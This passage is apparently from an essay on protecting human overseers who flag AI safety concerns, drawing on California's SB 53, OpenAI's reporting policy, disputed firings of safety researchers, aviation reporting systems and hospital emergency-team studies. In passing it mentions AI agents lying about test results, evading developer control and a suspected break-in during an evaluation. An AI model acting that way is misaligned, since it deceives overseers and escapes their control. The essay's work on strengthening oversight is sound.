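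The executives were entitled to consider how a delay would affect the release date, but their answer was unsound because the date had no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough.

### "Reasonable cause to believe"

The legal standard closest to a sound flag appears in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI signed in September 2025. It protects certain employees from retaliation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that what they report reveals a serious danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this standard as favorable to whistleblowers and consistent with California's older law.

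However, if a report doesn't involve a breach of the law, SB 53 covers it only when the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control or helping someone create a biological weapon. An agent that lies about its test results would rarely meet this definition.

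It isn't obvious how this standard applies to weak suspicions. An overseer who sees a 1% chance that an agent will cause a catastrophe doesn't believe it will happen, but she may reasonably believe there is a substantial danger. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to calculate.

The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees. They can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as intended, have their identity leak, and have no claim under the law.

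OpenAI's policy of January 2026 combines the two ideas. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a concern about AI safety needs further attention. The word "may" helps because a flag with a 5% chance of being right can easily satisfy it. The policy defines a bad-faith report as one the person knows is false or misleading. Neither definition covers someone who sincerely believes something without good reason, and an employer should say explicitly that such a person won't be punished either.

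### Who is left out

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a narrow reading could limit it to part of the safety team. Other employees are protected when they report a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

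Contractors have neither protection unless a court decides that they are really employees. This is a serious omission because AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as LawAI notes. Outside organizations that evaluate models aren't covered either.

OpenAI's policy is broader and applies to contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. Its European appendix extends protection to subcontractors and job applicants where EU law requires it. But under the policy, contractors are supposed to take suspected misconduct to their own employer first, unless it is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. An annotator's agency may not want to annoy its biggest client. The agency or the client can also punish her by giving her less work, without dismissing her.

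An employer could protect contractors by writing the same promise into its contracts with agencies. It could also let annotators report flags to it directly, and require a recorded reason whenever someone loses work soon after raising a flag.

The penalties for retaliation are weak even when the law covers the employee. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine for retaliation is at most about ten minutes' revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the employee can seek damages or a court order and the law shifts the burden of proof in her favor.

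### Performance reviews and dismissals

OpenAI's policy lists demotion, harassment and isolation as possible forms of retaliation, but states that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". Some exception like this is necessary, because otherwise an employee who expected a bad review could prevent it by raising a concern.

The exception leaves open whether unconfirmed flags can count against someone. Suppose a manager writes that an overseer "raised 12 concerns this year, and none of them was real". The manager may honestly see that as evidence of poor judgment, but if each flag had a 10% chance of being right, there was a 28% chance that none would be confirmed.

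An employer can close this gap by barring performance reviews from counting how many of an overseer's flags were refuted. Reviews can still consider how sound the flags were, as judged by someone who didn't know the verdicts, and the overseer's results, as measured by scores on seeded cases and stated probabilities. If a review is unusually negative and follows a flag about the manager's own project, a second manager should evaluate the overseer's work independently.

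Dismissals raise the same problem with higher stakes. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He regarded talking to METR as his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

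NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three fired employees considered the company's reasons for firing them pretexts, which OpenAI denied. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, but a broad confidentiality rule also gives it a convenient way to remove critics.

The legal protections may not help much in such a dispute. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues within the company, but not those made to outside evaluators. An employer that works with evaluators should therefore put in writing what staff may tell them, and let someone outside the management chain review any dismissal of a person who has raised safety concerns.

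The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. This could happen even if the firings were justified, because colleagues respond to what they think happened.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its pilots misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

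The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to its database. The FAA has also promised not to use the reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes.

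Pilots who report their own violations get limited immunity. The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

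Overseers usually report what an AI did rather than their own mistakes, so they should need less immunity than pilots. But an overseer sometimes realizes that she missed misbehavior in a transcript she passed last week, and if she expects a penalty, she has a reason to say nothing. An employer could copy the FAA and waive any penalty for an honest miss that she reports within ten days of noticing it.

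NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives around 100,000 a year, roughly 20 times as many. Air traffic has grown much less. Immunity probably helped, but so did electronic forms and airlines' own reporting programs, which forward many reports to NASA.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made aviation reports confidential and protected reporters from punishment, except for gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offense not to report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The new duty to report may explain part of the increase.

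It is much harder to show that reporting made flying safer. A joint government and industry safety team that used such reports estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But better aircraft, warning systems and training also improved safety over that period, and no country kept a comparable group of airlines without a reporting system.

### Drawing the line at recklessness

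Aviation and medicine often call their approach *just culture*. The psychologist James Reason argued in 1997 that an organization can't forgive everything, because staff would see that as unfair, but that it will hear about few mistakes if it punishes them all. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later set out three categories for hospitals. They can be adapted to flags:

| Behavior | Example | Response |
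|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A monitor reads a transcript carefully but overlooks the line that authorized an upload. | Show her the line and check whether the log makes such lines hard to find. |
| Risky habit | A monitor flags sessions from their summaries because his quota leaves no time to read them. | Coach him and change the quota. |
| Recklessness or dishonesty | A monitor invents a step that isn't in the transcript. | Discipline. |

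Reason also recommended a *substitution test*, in which reviewers ask whether a similarly trained person might have done the same thing in the same situation. If several experienced monitors would also have overlooked the line, punishing one of them won't prevent the next mistake. Like graders, the reviewers should not know whether the flag was confirmed.

### Error reports and emergency calls in hospitals

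In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, compared surveys of nursing teams in eight hospital units with the number of medication errors that researchers had detected in each unit. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher error rates, the opposite of what she had expected. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

Edmondson argued in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) that researchers found more errors in the better teams because their members were more willing to discuss them. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results visited the units and also found that people spoke more openly in those with more detected errors. With only eight units, the study can't show that openness caused the difference, but it is a good reason not to assume that a team with few flags is safe.

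Many hospitals go further and let staff call for help before they are sure it is needed. A *medical emergency team* comes to any patient whose vital signs cross certain limits, or whom a nurse is simply worried about. These hospitals typically tell staff that nobody will criticize them for an unnecessary call.

The largest randomized trial, known as MERIT, assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to continue as before. The results, published by Hillman and colleagues in 2005, were:

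| For every 1,000 admissions | Without the new team | With the new team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the difference in harm could easily have been due to chance. One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that staff still often didn't call. They called for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Six months may also have been too short for nurses to start trusting the promise.

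Later evidence is more encouraging. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) combined 29 studies and found that these teams were associated with 13% fewer deaths among adults in hospital and 35% fewer cardiac arrests. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after introducing a team, so other improvements in care may explain some of the benefit. At one Australian hospital, researchers estimated that every 17 or so additional calls prevented one cardiac arrest. If that is right, the system was worth having even though most calls prevented no arrest.

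None of these studies isolates the effect of freedom from blame, because each hospital also introduced a team that responded to calls. That is a reason to protect AI overseers and improve the response to their flags at the same time, since a promise not to punish flagging is unlikely to reduce harm if nobody acts on the flags.

### What the receiver owes

The person who receives a flag should acknowledge it, decide by a deadline, record a reason if they take no action, and allow someone to review that decision later.

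An acknowledgment can be automatic, but it should name the person responsible for the flag. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia about why people don't report incidents. The most common barrier was a lack of feedback, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses cited. Overseers can get an acknowledgment immediately and the results in their weekly summary.

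OpenAI's policy is more specific about handling misconduct reports than AI safety concerns. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. For safety concerns, it promises a review by the compliance team and relevant experts but sets no deadline. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring monthly updates to people who use the internal channel it created and quarterly reports to the company's board.

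Severe flags need much shorter deadlines. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a rule for the most serious alerts from its monitoring software. If the teams on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, the teams would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was a false alarm.

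This rule will cause many unnecessary pauses. If 5% of such alerts are real and responders can't quickly rule out the rest, 19 out of 20 pauses will interrupt harmless work. That may be worthwhile when a break-in would do 200 times as much harm as a pause, but responders will be pressured to dismiss alerts as false alarms too easily. OpenAI is also developing a procedure for handling misalignment that employees notice, and it would make sense to give severe flags from people the same deadline.

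Ordinary flags can wait longer, perhaps five working days, if there are enough reviewers to meet that deadline without rushing.

A recorded reason for taking no action should state what the receiver checked, why the risk seemed low enough to accept and who accepted it. "We need to release on time" includes none of these. An executive could instead write that agents in the evaluation have no access to outside systems, that an engineer tested this last week and that a two-week delay isn't justified. That reason might be wrong, but the overseer can challenge it, and a later reviewer can judge whether it was sound. The record also protects the receiver. If the on-call staff in June had good reasons for their advice, a note from that day would be their best defense.

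When a reason involves secrets that the overseer isn't allowed to know, the receiver can tell her that the reason is on file and that someone outside the project has read it. OpenAI's policy already describes a standard for such a reader, who should determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The overseer should also be able to take the flag to someone more senior without the receiver's permission.

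Reviewing dismissed flags later is worthwhile partly because weak evidence adds up. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a group of agents is doing something dangerous, and three teams each notice something that is five times as likely if it is:

| Flags considered together | Chance of danger |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.5% |
| Two | 2.4% |
| Three | 11% |

If the organization's threshold is 5%, each team can reasonably dismiss its own flag, but the three together clearly justify an investigation. This assumes the observations are independent, since three reports of the same event would add much less evidence. When a new flag arrives, software should search for dismissed flags about the same agents, and a person should check whether they are related. At OpenAI, such a search on July 5 could have connected the compromised service with what staff had seen in May and June, if both had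 been written down.

Someone should also review a random sample of dismissals every few months. Like the people who grade flags, the reviewer should not know what happened afterwards. If reviewers only look at dismissals that preceded a disaster, they will blame receivers for bad luck and miss careless dismissals that happened to do no harm.

### Does protection shield the careless?

If overseers can't be punished for false alarms, some will probably stop taking care, and a few may raise flags to protect themselves from criticism of their other work.

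An employer can protect overseers from punishment without rewarding bad work. Grades, audits and seeded cases will still show which overseers are often careless, and the employer can retrain them or move them to other jobs. The employer can also still discipline overseers who invent evidence, just as the FAA's immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations.

Punishing careless flags more widely would discourage some careful overseers from flagging, as would a charge for every unsound flag. Suppose a team receives 200 flags a day, of which 10 are careless, and closes those 10 with a two-minute check each, which takes 20 minutes in total. If the threat of punishment stopped all 10 but also made overseers withhold a tenth of the other 190, the team would save 20 minutes a day and lose 19 flags. If each of those 19 had an 8% chance of being right, the team would miss about three real cases every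 two days.

The objection is stronger when a flag can do harm by itself. Under a rule like OpenAI's, one severe flag could stop an expensive experiment, and a false accusation against a colleague could damage their career. Before acting on such a flag, an employer can ask for more evidence or have a second person confirm it within minutes. The overseer should still be free to raise the flag, because whoever receives it decides whether to stop the experiment.
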